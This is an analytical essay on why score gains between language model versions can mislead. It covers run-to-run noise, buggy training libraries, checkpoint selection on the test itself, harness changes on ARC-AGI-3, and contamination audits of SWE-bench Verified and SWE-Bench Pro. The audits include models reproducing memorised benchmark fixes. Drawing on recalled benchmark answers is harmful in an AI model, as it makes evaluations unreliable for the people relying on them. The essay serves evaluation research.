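Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise by running nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst cases on AIME and AMC. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in their main AIME 2024 results is 8.9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, but several of the published results they examined came from a single run.

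The settings mattered about as much. Changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, though about half of that could be noise if each score was averaged over ten runs. Limits on answer length in the original papers ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and short limits cut models off before they reached an answer. A developer who raises the limit between two versions will record a gain even if the model is no better at mathematics.

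### Faults in the training software

A baseline can also be too low because the baseline model was badly trained. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that this problem explained a series of reported improvements from methods that blend supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one stage. The methods' developers had compared them with the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, or with fine-tuning alone, starting from the same model.

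To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into small groups, then adds up each group's contribution to the change in the model's weights. From September 2024, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had a fault that discarded every contribution except the first group's when part of the calculation ran in the computer's main memory. A second fault, in OpenRLHF, averaged the groups' averages without allowing for the groups' lengths, so a word in a group of short answers counted for more than a word in a group of long ones. Neither fault stopped the training or produced an error message.

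The researchers repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each repair in turn, three times per setting, and averaged the scores over six benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3% |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4% |
| Both repaired | 54.0% |
| Independently written program | 53.8% |

The last two rows match, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The new methods ran in software that did not use DeepSpeed, so the fault in DeepSpeed lowered only the baseline score.

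With sound fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best blended method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach led by 22.2 points. The best blended method on Qwen had a weak baseline for a different reason. Its comparison model was fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-tenth of that in the other papers. When that model was trained with better settings, the method's lead over fine-tuning alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

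These results undermine the published comparisons more than the methods. Limozin and colleagues took most of the rival scores from the original papers and reran only two of the methods, once each. For two papers, they could not confirm which fine-tuning setup the original researchers had used. On three tests outside mathematics, one blended method still scored higher, 62.5% to 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues also do not settle whether a blended stage would help a model already fine-tuned properly.

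A developer comparing versions of its own model runs the same risk. If it fixes such a fault and introduces a new training method at the same time, the new method will get the credit for the gains from both.

### Picking the best checkpoint on the test itself

Developers save many checkpoints during training and have to choose one. If they choose by score on the benchmark they then report, that score will be too high even if all the checkpoints are equally good. When the scores scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected best score is

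average + m × σ

where m depends on the number of checkpoints. For a normal distribution it is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a run-to-run deviation of 5 points, the best of ten equal checkpoints will score about 7.7 points above their average, which is more than two AIME problems. A second run of the chosen checkpoint would on average lose the whole bonus.

Reporting the best of ten equal checkpoints adds a bonus from luck, which counts as a gain if the earlier version had only one try. The bonus cancels out if the developer reports the best of ten equal checkpoints for the earlier version too. Averaging 16 runs of each checkpoint reduces the standard deviation to 1.25 points and the bonus to 1.9. More runs do not remove the luck of a checkpoint happening to suit these particular 30 questions. To avoid that, the developer has to choose the checkpoint on one set of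 questions and report its score on another.

Readers can seldom tell how much selection went into a published score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, and found that several figures had changed within hours. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the company might have rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered last-minute changes normal because developers are still settling the checkpoint and harness in the final days before a launch.

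The changes do not prove that OpenAI selected favourable runs. One of them shows an advantage of self-comparison, which is that the gap between two versions can change less than either version's score. The reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2.0% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, before both returned to their original values. Astra's lead over Sol only moved between 8.0 and 7.4 percentage points.

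OpenAI's estimate of the noise can also be used to judge the gaps in its own table. Astra leads Sol there by 1.4 points on DeepSWE, a programming test, and by 0.4 on LifeSciBench, a science test. Differences of a few points could come from the checkpoint, the scaffold or the run.

### Changes of harness between versions

GPT-6 Astra's launch page also shows a much larger gain, which comes from both a new model and a new harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, OpenAI lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models ran in different harnesses. Sol used the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and Astra used one with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. A footnote mentions Astra's changed settings but not that Sol's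 score came without them.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard one. The two figures on the launch page differ by 92 points. When both models use the standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points come from moving Astra to a different harness.

About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights.

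The new harness thus added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, although on different sets of games. Because its effect varies by model, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a comparison that mixes harnesses. The effect also varies with reasoning effort. Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on effort, but between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting in OpenAI's harness.

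OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is right. OpenAI argues that its settings match the way people use its models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize holds that comparisons are fair when every model runs on one standard setup without company-specific settings. Either harness can show what changed between Sol and Astra if both models use it. Comparing later versions on this test will show little with either harness, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

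A limit on the length of a run can distort the older version's score in the same way. OpenAI built a small test from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, because models might have learned about older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to the page's notes, Sol's score is an artefact of the 300-turn limit, and the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times 5.5% but only 3.4 times 11.5%. According to Forlini, OpenAI had briefly published the 11.5% figure, then considered withdrawing it because it came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

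Marie (2026) writes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that launch tables generally favor the new model. It gets a fresh run with the latest harness and careful tuning, while the models it is compared with may keep older scores or scores copied from elsewhere. Marie is mainly concerned with rivals' models, but a developer can treat its own previous model the same way.

His examples also show why both scores should come from the same source. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Anthropic reported 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta reported 46.7%. OpenAI's page lists Sol at 18.1% and the new model, Astra, at 41.4%, a gain of 23 points. A reader who took Sol's score from Meta's table and Astra's from OpenAI's would conclude that Astra was five points worse.

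OpenAI handled Tau2-Bench more carefully in an earlier launch. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports telecom scores of 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Both models used the benchmark's original prompts, so changes to the prompts cannot explain the gain of 5.2 points. Results from other companies are left out because those companies had adjusted the prompts. The gain equals about six of the 114 tasks and is slightly larger than the roughly four points that Wang's rule of thumb requires.

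### Benchmarks that only the developer can run

The GPT-5.5 page also reports results on Expert-SWE, a private OpenAI benchmark of long programming tasks. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 solved 73.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* notes that OpenAI compares the new model only with its own previous one.

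This comparison has some of the strengths of self-comparison. The same company tested both models at the same reasoning setting and reports that the newer one used fewer tokens, so a larger token budget does not explain the difference. Private tasks are also less likely to appear in public web text.

But the page does not give the number of tasks, so readers can't judge whether the 4.6-point gain is more than noise. By Wang's rule, Expert-SWE would need about 375 tasks for a gain of that size to be clearly distinguishable from noise. With 100 tasks, the gain would be about one standard error. Outsiders also can't check whether the tests accept all correct solutions, or whether the training data included similar tasks. A company that uses a private benchmark to guide its training can overfit to it even if none of its tasks leak.

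Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes a similar complaint about Expert-SWE and internal tests at Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor. He argues that private benchmarks should come with the same evidence as public ones, including how the tasks were reviewed and what was done to limit leaks.

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic plotted scores on an internal coding test against the number of tokens used, at every effort level. This is more useful than a pair of percentages because it lets readers compare the versions at the same number of tokens. The newer model tends to write more at high effort, so comparing only the best scores would not separate improved ability from the effect of writing more.

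Rivals' scores help readers judge the size of a gain on a private benchmark, and companies sometimes publish them. On OpenAI's internal database-migration tasks, Astra scored 63.9%, up from Sol's 42.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8% on the same tasks and the older Fable 5 scored 50.3%, so Sol had been well behind, and about 15 of the 21 points Astra gained were catching up. Companies can also have good reasons to leave rivals out. OpenAI omitted the Fable models from an internal chemistry test because they refused most of the questions.

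Outside testers can run successive versions too, and they don't choose their tests to suit a particular launch. One of them, Artificial Analysis, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On the version of the index in OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, despite Astra's large gains elsewhere in the table. TNW reports that Astra improved at avoiding false answers and at long knowledge work but got worse at scientific Python and reasoning over long texts.

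Comparing scores on an index requires the same care as comparing scores on a single benchmark, because the index's contents change. Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to harder tasks just after Astra's launch. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November Astra scored about 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5 points higher. Comparing the successor's 62 with Astra's 61 from September would show a gain of only one point.

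## Scores on old questions against scores on new ones

A tester can look for signs that a model saw benchmark questions in training by comparing its scores on questions published before and after its training cut-off. The cut-off is the date after which the developer added no more training text. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions cannot show whether either version saw them in training. If a model solves 80% of the problems published before its cut-off and 60% of equally hard problems published later, exposure to the older problems is a likely cause of the 20-point gap.

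Outsiders can compare scores on old and new questions for any model they can query, because they need neither the training data nor the weights. But they need the right date to separate old questions from new ones, and the two sets have to be equally hard. The model's release date is safer than its published cut-off, which may cover only the pre-training text, while post-training uses newer material. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each event and flagged any model released after the contest.

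### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, using students' results to correct for difficulty. They assumed that a model should rank about the same among the human contestants in both years. For example, if a student needed 50% to beat nine tenths of the others in 2025 and 60% in 2024, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 exam. A higher score on the 2024 exam would be suspicious.

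Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this correction predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less prominent contest, probably because fewer training sets include it.

An excess of 10 to 20 points is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference between two scores of 70% on different 30-question papers has a standard error of about 12 points, and pairing can't reduce it because the questions differ. Testing more models adds little evidence, since the same two papers are used for all of them. If the 2025 questions happened to be unusually hard for language models, every model would show an excess for 2024. Students' results correct for this only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both students and models. QwQ-Preview's excess of 40 points is too large to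 explain this way.

There is more direct evidence of exposure for Alibaba's later Qwen3 models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the question-completion test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given the first 40% of each question, Qwen3-30B-A3B completed a third of the AIME 2024 questions word for word and none of the AIME 2025 questions. It gave the right answer to only 13% of the AIME 2024 questions from these fragments, so it often reproduced the wording without producing the answer. The Qwen models were not consistently better than a small Llama model at completing questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so the AIME 2024 result doesn't just reflect a general skill at guessing how questions end.

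Tu and colleagues argue that gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should count as provisional until the developer also reports results on at least one test set that the model cannot complete in this way.

### Contests differ in difficulty

The main objection to comparing scores across years is that some exams are harder than others. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, tested several models on AIME papers from 1983 to 2025 and found that scores varied widely by year. Most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 papers than on the rest. The 1994 problems have been public for decades, so lack of exposure can hardly explain the low scores on them, and the low 2025 scores might also be due to a hard exam.

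Scores also tended to be lower on more recent exams. The exams may have become harder, or models may have seen more of the older problems in training, because these have had more time to spread across the web.

Besides human results, a tester can use a reference model that saw neither paper. Its drop from the old paper to the new one estimates the change in difficulty, which the tester subtracts from the drop of the model under test:

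excess drop = (old score − new score) − (reference model's old score − its new score)

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. OpenAI's o3-mini can serve as the reference for AIME because *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's cut-off as October 2023, before either exam. The table applies the formula to the scores that Abdin and colleagues report.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop | Excess over o3-mini's drop |
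|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3% | 53.0% | 2.3 | −3.2 |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | 3.2 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6% | 63.1% | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | 17.8 | 12.3 |

All six models scored lower in 2025, as one would expect if the exam was harder. Only the last excess is large, and it is uncertain because the AIME 2024 scores are averages of five runs. Abdin and colleagues found that two such averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME.

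The reference model, o3-mini, is also stronger than the others. A model that can solve most hard questions loses few points when an exam gets harder, so o3-mini's drop may understate how much the harder exam lowered weaker models' scores. This may explain Phi-4-reasoning's excess drop, because its developers had filtered AIME 2024 out of its training data, though the filter could have missed reworded copies.

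### Training gains on the older and newer papers

A more useful test of a training gain is whether it also appears on the newer exam. The checkpoints from before and after training are both tested on both exams, so a harder exam lowers both scores and the effect of its difficulty on the gain largely cancels out. The table shows how much five models gained from reinforcement learning. The Phi figures are from Abdin and colleagues, and the rest are from Tu and colleagues, who averaged 32 runs.

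| Trained model | AIME 2024 before | Gain | AIME 2025 before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 1 | 31.2% | 14.5 | 24.1% | 9.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 53.2% | 13.7 | 39.0% | 12.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 67.8% | 9.5 | 48.3% | 17.7 |
| Polaris-4B | 72.4% | 7.5 | 62.6% | 15.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 74.6% | 6.7 | 63.1% | 14.9 |

If the training had mainly strengthened remembered answers, the gains should have been larger on the older paper, AIME 2024. They were larger there for two models and smaller for three, but those three had the highest starting scores on AIME 2024, which left them less room to improve. Scores were already higher on the 2024 paper before this training, so the training did not cause that difference.

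Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the most convincing case. Abdin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score, so its 6.7-point gain on that exam includes some luck. It gained more, 14.9 points, on AIME 2025, which they did not use to choose the checkpoint and which took place after they had finalised the training data. The other four developers released their models after AIME 2025, so their training data could have included its questions.

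Version 2 of the Nemotron model scored 6.2 points higher than version 1 on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points lower on AIME 2025. Memorizing the 2024 questions or tuning to them would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since each year's set has only 30 questions.

AIME 2026 is new only for models whose training text ended before the contest. The 2027 contest will have only 15 new questions instead of the usual 30, because the MAA has dropped AIME II for that year. If a model scores around 90% on the 90 questions from 2024–2026, its score on those 15 would have to be more than about 16 points lower for the drop to be statistically significant.

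Other contests can supply more questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025 and 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT. It describes AIME 2025 as a recent set that can reduce the risk of contamination, but only for models whose training data ended before the exam in February 2025.

### LiveCodeBench's dated windows

Because LiveCodeBench's problems carry contest dates, a tester can score a model on problems from any span of months, called a window. To compare several models fairly, the tester uses only problems from after the latest of their cut-offs. Where a developer had not published a cut-off, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date.

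The sharpest drop was in a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had only been pre-trained. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, around its stated training cut-off. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

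Harder problems probably don't explain the sharp drop in DeepSeek's scores, because GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months. All models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level, which suggests that the exposure came mainly from LeetCode problems and their solutions.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured such drops by comparing each model's score on problems from the 160 days before its cut-off with its score on problems from the 160 days after. They then subtracted the change in two reference models' scores. By their account, the reference models' cut-offs fall after the last problem. These models may have seen every problem, but they should have seen problems from both periods equally, so a change in their scores reflects a difference in difficulty.

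The excess drop was 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested. Also correcting for the problems' difficulty labels reduced the drop to 8.9 points for GPT-4o and 7.9 for Claude, and Claude's drop was no longer significant.

DeepSeek-R1 is a doubtful choice as one of the two reference models because it may have the same cut-off as GPT-4o, October 2023. Zhang, Dev and colleagues give R1's cut-off as October 2023 or July 2024, depending on the version. If R1's score also dropped at GPT-4o's cut-off, subtracting that drop would make GPT-4o's look too small. Using only the other reference model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives an estimate of 9.4 points, so including R1 makes little difference here.

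A reference model that is too weak causes a bigger error. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 predates nearly all the problems, but its scores followed a different pattern over time from GPT-4o's. Using it as the reference raised the estimates to between 14.5 and 16.8 points.

Zhang and Stadie found no clear drop at the cut-off in models trained on text up to 2024. The estimates for GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 were close to zero, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points, so a moderate leak could have gone unnoticed. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points. A leak would not produce a negative value, so GPT-5 and the reference models must have responded differently to the later problems.

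These estimates apply only to problems dated close to the cut-off. When Zhang and Stadie tried to calculate a correction for GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark, the result ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points depending on the method.

Problems from a given window don't stay new, because they remain online with their solutions and become part of the training text for later models. Jain and colleagues compared models on problems from September 2023 to May 2024, which were new to the models of the time but not to current ones. The public problems stop at April 2025, so a developer whose model was trained on later text would have to collect recent contest problems itself to get a clean window.

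Developers also use different windows. Abdin and colleagues' table gives Phi-4-reasoning's score for August 2024 to January 2025, QwQ-32B's for August 2024 to February 2025 and EXAONE Deep's for September 2024 to February 2025. Some of the difference between such scores may come from the extra or missing months.

### Software tasks collected month by month

SWE-rebench, from the cloud-computing company Nebius, applies the same idea to software repair. A program collects recent problem reports and fixes from GitHub and builds a test environment for each. Readers can use the public leaderboard to compare models on tasks from the months they choose.

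Monthly batches are small. If a month provides 50 tasks and a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 7 points. A change between two such months would have to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. Difficulty also depends on which projects were active that month. Both problems matter less when two checkpoints attempt the same batch, because a tester can compare them task by task.

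Software also changes over time, unlike school mathematics. A new coding task may depend on a library version released after the model's training cut-off, so the model may do worse on new tasks even if none of the old ones leaked into its training data.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this kind of false alarm with questions about real-world events. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' cut-offs, so the training text could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, relative to human forecasts. When the researchers tested all five models on questions from the same short period, the gaps almost disappeared. The models' training text was more informative about the months just after their cut-offs than about later ones.

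### New papers with old problems, and gaps that stay small

A new contest can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 contest problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easy, so they probably had little effect on strong models' scores. If a model would have solved 90% of the eight AIME problems anyway, recall could add at most about 0.8 of a problem, or 2.7 percentage points, to its score. But familiar problems in the new contest can also narrow the gap between scores on the old and new contests, which can hide exposure to the old one.

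A gap can also be small because the older questions were harder. Suppose a model solves 70% of both the old and the new problems, but would have solved only 50% of the old ones without exposure. The leak raised its score on the old problems by 20 points, yet the comparison shows no gap. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that without outside information, such as results from a suitable reference model, no number of additional questions can separate the effect of a leak from that of other differences between the periods.

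Even with the same kind of source, whether scores drop after a model's cut-off can depend on how closely the questions follow the original text. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into multi-step problems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cut-offs. When the researchers instead blanked out words in abstracts and asked models to fill them in, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cut-offs on one collection of mathematics papers.

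The result was similar on LiveCodeBench. When a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions, the drop in scores at the cut-off largely disappeared. The models had probably seen the original problems, but the new wording no longer triggered recall. If so, the rewritten problems are a fairer test than the originals. However, rewriting does not always prevent recall, as the *CleanScore* experiment showed.

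## Task-by-task audits of SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Comparing old and new questions can suggest that a benchmark has leaked, but judging whether a particular task is fair requires reading the task, its hidden tests and the models' failed attempts. OpenAI did this in 2026, first for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had released, and then for SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement.

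### Narrow tests and wide tests

For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and picked out 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accept only one way of writing the repair. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wanted the diagrams it draws to show the data types that programmers declare. The programmer who added this feature wrote a new function called get_annotation for part of it, and the test file starts by importing a function of that name. The problem report never mentions the name. A model that builds the feature without using it fails with an import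 error before any test of the diagrams runs.

Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning they check for things the description does not ask for. One involves a function in SymPy, the algebra library, that looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A single code change fixed three problems with this function. The task description mentions only that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p, but the tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

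The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

All 82 had passed OpenAI's screening in 2024. The 2026 reviewers had a better idea of where to look because they focused on tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### A ceiling near 84%

If no model can honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score on SWE-bench Verified is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left room for an honest gain of 2.7 points. That is less than the roughly 3.5 points that Wang's rule of thumb requires.

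The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 often failed to solve, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably include few impossible ones, because o3 solved them regularly, though some of their tests may be too lenient. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, which would mean a maximum score of at least 90%. It based this partly on the fact that every task comes from a fix that the project's maintainers had accepted. An accepted fix shows that a task has a correct solution, but not that its tests accept other correct solutions.

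The 82 tasks are also probably not all impossible. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". A model might guess the name get_annotation, or infer it from the names of the project's other functions. The top ten agents on the July 2026 leaderboard had solved 449 of the 500 tasks between them, so they must have passed at least 31 of the 82.

Developers have also reported scores far above 84%. A page titled *SWE-bench Pro* from Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model passed 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the faulty ones. Scores can therefore exceed 84%, but 84% could still be close to the limit on scores earned without inside knowledge, depending on how the models passed the faulty tasks.

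### Signs of recall

OpenAI became suspicious of its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, use a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have introduced such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it then added one to its solution. Django's release notes list the parameter under version 4.1.

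Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so suspicious successes on these tasks could account for a rise of that size. OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had already solved, so it is unclear whether they do.

To find out how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns per task to elicit details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

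All three models reproduced specific details. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out the problem and the fix, which changes the last symbol of a pattern for checking usernames. Claude quoted the four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed, and the comment above them. GPT-5.2, shown a fragment of a Django report about a missing username, produced the exact condition that the human programmer had added, which also covers a missing password.

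This is good evidence that all three developers' training data included some of the answers, though these may have come from somewhere other than the benchmark's files. A task's ID contains the project's name and the number of the original code change on GitHub, and later versions of the software include the repairs. A developer could filter out every copy of SWE-bench Verified and still train on solutions by including a current copy of Django.

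OpenAI does not show how many points this exposure added. It published a few striking examples, but not the number of tasks each model could reproduce or scores with those tasks left out. A model that remembers a repair might have been able to work it out anyway, especially one as small as the username repair, which changes one symbol in two places. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, but gives no figure for the difference. This evidence is not enough to support its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure.

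### Memorization footnotes

In a footnote on its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that its memorization screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version. It also says that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held when it excluded every problem with signs of memorization. Morph lists Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of 34 tasks.

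If recall of the flagged problems had produced that lead, removing them should have eliminated it, so the check is some evidence of a real improvement. But the footnote gives neither the number of flagged problems nor the scores without them, and a lead can "hold" while shrinking considerably. A screen that looks for reproduced text could also miss a model that has memorised only the name of a hidden function, which may be enough to pass a task with narrow tests.

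The coding table on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk beside SWE-Bench Pro, with a note that AI labs have seen signs of memorization on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, GPT-5.4 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 64.3%. The note doesn't identify the affected models, so readers can't tell whether to discount Anthropic's lead, OpenAI's gain or both. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is only about seven of 731 tasks, which is well within the noise.

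Ganhotra objects that the companies keep reporting the scores even though they know enough to add such footnotes. He also points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either audit. Without those verdicts, nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. This omission is one reason he calls for an audit trail with every leaderboard.

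### The replacement and its faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the newer benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, and the reference patches change an average of 107 lines across four files. The 731 public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected these licences to deter AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale keeps the other 858 in reserve.

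Scale also tried to prevent the faults found in the older benchmark. People rewrote the problem descriptions, added a list of requirements, specified the functions a solution had to provide where necessary, and checked the tests for relevance. When OpenAI probed for memorization, it found fewer and milder signs in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could produce a complete reference patch.

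The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks using Claude and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task asks for a change to the forum software NodeBB so that invited users can register without an email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so a model could skip the main request and still pass.

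Another task comes from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off. When its programmers first wrote the condition "is not one of", they mistakenly made it behave like "is one of", and Scale copied the tests from that time. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The right answer is yes, but the test passes only if the code returns no, so a model has to reproduce the programmers' mistake to pass.

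OpenAI reached a similar view in July. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it ran an automatic filter over the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 of them. AI agents with access to the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

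The faults included overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which OpenAI had earlier called narrow and wide tests. Others were weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, where the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

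OpenAI had a commercial interest in this verdict. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026, the same week as the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. Morph lists that model at 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%. But the LessWrong audit had found the same kinds of fault months earlier, and anyone can check the published examples. The exact share of faulty tasks is less certain. A reader of the LessWrong post who had audited the whole set considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and OpenAI's engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

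### How a score can exceed the ceiling

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a model could pass at most about 70% of them, or 512 tasks, but the best model passed about 587.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks can still be passed, and weak tests make a task easier to pass. OpenAI's engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling on scores.

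| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other faults, which may block honest solutions | 170 | 180 |
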